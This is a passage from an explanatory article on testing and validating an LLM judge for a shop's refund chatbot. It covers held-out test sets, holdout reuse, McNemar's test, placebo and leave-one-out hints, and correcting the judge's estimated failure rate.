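Before the test, the shop records the exact wording of both prompts, the judge's model version and settings, and the measures it will report. It makes no further changes after that. If the expert can't decide between three versions of a hint, they should choose one using the tuning answers and test only that one.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose SIREN, an alternative for teams that want to keep several candidates. The team freezes its shortlist and repeatedly splits a fresh pool of examples into two parts. One part sets each candidate's weight, and the other scores the weighted result. The average over many splits estimates how well the shortlist performs when weighted this way, which isn't quite the same as the score of the single prompt a team would use.

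The judge grades all 200 answers once with the baseline prompt and once with the hints. Some verdicts might change even without the hints, because judges can be inconsistent from run to run. A second baseline run shows how many do. The COBOL study reported its rediscovery rate without this check.

If the expert reads the judge's mistakes, adds exemptions to the hints and retests on the same answers, the new score is no longer a held-out score, because those answers have shaped the hints.

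A held-out set can give a misleading score even if nobody reads it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* with 20,000 artificial records. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in one half of the data and kept those that also did in the held-out half. A classifier built from 500 of them scored over 63% on the held-out half. Each check revealed very little about the held-out data, but thousands of checks together revealed enough to inflate the score.

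People do the same in practice. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper from the same group, gives the example of Kaggle's competitions to build the best predictive model. Competitors can repeatedly submit models for scoring on a fixed test set, but the organisers evaluate the final entries on data that nobody has used. Comparing the two scores often reveals significant overfitting.

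The refund shop would make far fewer comparisons. Under the same assumptions as before, choosing the best of five versions would add about 1.8 points by luck on 200 answers, compared with 2.6 points on 100 answers.

Dwork and colleagues also describe Thresholdout, a way to reuse a held-out set without letting the analyst see its scores directly. If the training and held-out scores are close, the software returns the training score. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and it stops returning scores after a set number of such cases. This prevented the overfitting in their experiment, but they had 10,000 held-out records. With 200 answers, the noise would probably hide a gain of a few points. A small team is better off following the advice in *AI Evals* to revise an overfitted judge and collect a new test set. The old test answers can then be used for tuning.

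### The refund judge on 200 new answers

In the invented example, the expert fails 80 of the 200 new answers, the same 40% as before. The two prompts give these results:

| | Baseline prompt | With the two hints |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers the judge fails (of 80) | 40 | 62 |
| Good answers the judge fails (of 120) | 12 | 20 |
| Failure recall | 50% | 77.5% |
| Pass recall | 90% | 83% |
| Agreement | 74% | 81% |
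| Cohen's kappa | 0.42 | 0.61 |

The judge catches 22 more bad answers and wrongly fails 8 more good ones. Kappa rises from 0.42 to 0.61, which means agreement is now 61% of the way from chance to perfect. Failure recall is still below 80%, which *Validate Evaluator* treats as the minimum for both recalls. The test has only 80 bad answers, so the 95% Wilson interval for failure recall is wide, from 67% to 85%, and the true value may be above or below the minimum.

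Agreement rose by 16 points, to 90%, on the reading sample and by 7 points on new answers. Some drop in the gain is normal on new examples. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 revise prompts for tasks such as law, maths and privacy. Across 17 revised prompts, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the examples used to choose them and 5.2 on new ones. Of the 12 revised prompts that beat the originals on the first set, 3 did worse than the originals on the second.

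The totals hide how many individual verdicts changed. Of Mitra and Mahmud's prompts, one for a legal task got one fewer answer right out of 49, but it had corrected 8 answers and broken 9. The refund results break down as follows:

| Answers | Number | Correct before | Correct after | Corrected | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad: deadline or fee error | 44 | 13 | 38 | 25 | 0 |
| Bad: any other error | 36 | 27 | 24 | 0 | 3 |
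| Good | 120 | 108 | 100 | 3 | 11 |
| Total | 200 | 148 | 162 | 28 | 14 |

The hints corrected 28 verdicts and broke 14 (these are regressions). McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only these 42 changed verdicts, because the other 158 reveal nothing about which prompt is better. If the prompts were equally good, each change would be as likely to be a correction as a regression, like a coin flip. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 28 to 14, in either direction, is

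$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{14}\binom{42}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{42} \approx 0.04$$

The 95% interval for the gain, in percentage points, is

$$100\times\left(\frac{28-14}{200} \pm 1.96\times\frac{\sqrt{42-14^2/200}}{200}\right) \approx 7 \pm 6.3$$

So the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 point to 13. The hints probably help, but the shop can't tell whether they help a little or a lot. Testing both prompts on the same answers made the estimate more precise. With the same percentages from two separate samples of 200, the interval would run from about −1 to 15. If the true gain is 7 points and the two prompts give different results as often as they did here, a test with 200 answers will fail to detect the gain about four times in ten. The shop would need roughly 330 answers for an 80% chance of detecting it.

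The gain came from the deadline and fee errors that the hints describe, for which the judge's recall rose from 30% to 86%. Its recall for other errors fell from 75% to 67%. The hints may have distracted the judge, but it missed only three of these other errors that it had caught without the hints and caught no new ones, which could easily be chance (p = 0.25). The extra false alarms are more worrying. With the hints, the judge rejected 11 good answers that it had accepted without them, and accepted 3 that it had rejected. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 6% of the time.

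Whether 22 more catches are worth 8 more false alarms depends partly on how often the assistant fails. If only 5% of its answers were bad and the judge's recall on good and bad answers stayed the same, the hints would lower agreement from 88% to 83%, because the judge would have many more good answers to misjudge. The hints raise agreement only if the assistant fails more than about 20% of the time. A team whose assistant fails less often might still want them if missing an error does much more harm than rechecking a good answer.

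Of the 18 bad answers that the judge still passes, 12 have errors that neither hint covers, so rewording the hints could help it catch at most 6. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, the judge got 49 of 120 held-out examples wrong under every version of its prompt, so switching versions could not have fixed those errors. The refund shop would probably gain more from reading fresh answers to look for another error type than from rewording the hints.

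### Finding out why agreement rose

The main test doesn't show how far the gain will generalize or which part of the prompt caused it. Five more tests can help, and three need no new labels.

| Test | What the shop changes | New labels? | A worrying result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another assistant | Answers come from a different model | Yes | The hints barely raise failure recall |
| Later period | Answers come from later months | Yes | The judge misses errors that no hint covers |
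| Another judge | A different model grades the same answers | No | Only the original judge improves |
| Placebo | The hints describe an irrelevant error | No | The placebo helps nearly as much |
| Leave one out | The prompt contains only one hint | No | The judge does as well without the other |

To test the hints on another assistant, the shop can give a second model the same 200 questions and have the expert grade its answers. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied a similar change with judges trained to pick the correct answer from a pair. On maths problems, judges trained on older, weaker models' answers always did worse on answers from newer, stronger models. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers held up much better on the weaker models' answers. All the judges also lost some accuracy on questions they hadn't seen in training,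 even when the answers came from the same models. A hint changes a judge far less than fine-tuning does, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests testing the hints again when the shop upgrades its assistant.

The test on a later period checks whether the hints still work when customers ask about different things, such as Christmas returns. In the *PromptOps* study of shop chatbots, a rewritten rubric's advantage disappeared when the mix of conversations changed.

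Running both prompts with a second judge takes little extra work because the labels already exist. If both judges improve, the hints probably contain information that models in general lack. If only the original judge improves, the expert may have fitted the wording to that model. But the second judge may also not have needed the hints, so the shop should compare how well the two judges perform without them.

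A placebo hint shows whether any added paragraph that ends in "fail" would have made the judge stricter. It should have the same structure and length as a real hint but describe an error that the assistant doesn't make. This one could replace the deadline hint:

> **Customer's name.** This applies when the answer addresses the customer by name or mentions the name on the order. Find the name in the customer's message or the order record, and compare it with the answer. Using another customer's name is an error. It is not an error to use only a first name, leave the name out, or omit accents that the order record has. Fail any answer that makes this error, even if everything else is right.

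The results already suggest that the hints did more than make the judge stricter. With the hints, the judge failed 30 more answers, about 22 bad and 8 good. Picking 30 at random from the 148 it had passed would have added about 8 bad answers and 22 good ones. But a stricter judge would probably first fail the answers it had come closest to failing before, so the placebo is a fairer comparison than random picking. If the placebo also raises recall for deadline and fee errors, the shop should credit the real hints only with the difference.

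The shop leaves out one hint at a time, running the judge with only the deadline hint and then with only the fee hint. *AI Evals* recommends the same method for finding out which background information a judge needs. If most of the false alarms disappear without the fee hint, the expert knows to fix that hint's wording. Dividing the 44 hinted errors between two types leaves few of each, so only large differences will be clear. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* used 200 held-out tasks to separate the effects of its two prompts because the 24 validation tasks were too noisy.

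These comparisons help explain the main result, and the shop should plan them before it sees that result. If the comparisons lead the shop to drop or rewrite a hint, it needs a new held-out set to test the revised prompt.

### Estimating the true failure rate

The test also measures the two recalls, which the shop can use to correct the judge's failure rate on answers that nobody has labelled. Suppose the judge, with the hints, fails 30% of 1,000 answers in a later month. These include bad answers that it caught and good ones that it wrongly failed. If $f$ is the true failure rate, then

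$$0.30 = 0.775f + (1-0.833)(1-f)$$

Solving for $f$ gives

$$f = \frac{0.30 + 0.833 - 1}{0.775 + 0.833 - 1} = \frac{0.133}{0.608} \approx 22\%$$

Lee and colleagues apply this correction to success rates. It is known as the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper. The judge's 30% is too high because most answers are good, so its false alarms outnumber the bad answers it misses.

The corrected figure is much less certain than one might expect from 1,000 answers, because the recalls come from only 200 labels. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 32%. *Validate Evaluator* includes code that calculates an interval by resampling the labelled answers but treats the judge's failure rate as exact. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, resamples the unlabelled answers too, which matters more when there are few of them.

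Most of the uncertainty here comes from pass recall. *Validate Evaluator* also advises improving pass recall first, but the reason it gives is wrong. The formula divides by the sum of both recalls minus 1, not by pass recall alone. The advice still works for the refund shop, because the large majority of its answers are good and errors in pass recall affect those answers. If most answers were bad, failure recall would matter more.

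The denominator measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad ones. When it is zero, the judge is no better than chance and the correction is useless. The hints raised the denominator from 0.40 to 0.61, which makes the corrected rate about a third more precise for the same number of labels.

The correction also assumes that the recalls still apply to the new answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) adds that the labelled and unlabelled samples must be independent, so the shop shouldn't estimate the recalls from any of the 1,000 answers.

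Fiedler shows that the correction can fail badly when recalls differ between models. When Gemma 4 31B judged answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for those from Gemma 3 12B. On maths questions it was nearly the same for both. In one comparison on the harder subject, correcting both models with shared recalls gave a confident result in the wrong direction. In simulations with a weak judge and a large difference between models, the correction was worse than none. If the 1,000 refund answers come from a new assistant, the shop should label some of them before it trusts the 22%.

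### When to test again

A new judge model is the easiest change to handle. The 200 labels remain valid, so the shop can run both prompts again in an afternoon. *Validate Evaluator* warns that providers sometimes update a model without notice, so the shop should record the exact model version. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cautions that a choice of judge can go out of date within months.

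A new assistant or a major change to the assistant's prompt requires new answers and new labels. The expert should also read some of the new answers to look for new types of error, since testing the old hints alone would only show that the judge is missing something, not what it is missing.

If the policy changes, some labels become wrong. Suppose the shop extends the return period from 30 days to 45. A refusal on day 35 was correct before and is now an error, but a judge following the deadline hint will still count 30 days. The shop has to rewrite the hint and regrade the affected answers. Otherwise, the judge's grades will agree perfectly with labels based on the old policy.

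Gradual changes are harder to notice. Commey recommends refreshing test sets periodically and lists warning signs, such as good test scores alongside poor results in use, or different results for paraphrased test cases. *AI Evals* suggests reviewing at least 100 fresh records every two to four weeks while a product is changing, and 10 to 20 a week in between, with a focus on unusual ones. Unusual records help a shop find new errors, but it also needs random answers to track its judge's recalls. If the refund expert grades 20 random answers a week without seeing the judge's verdicts, the shop will have another 200 in ten weeks.
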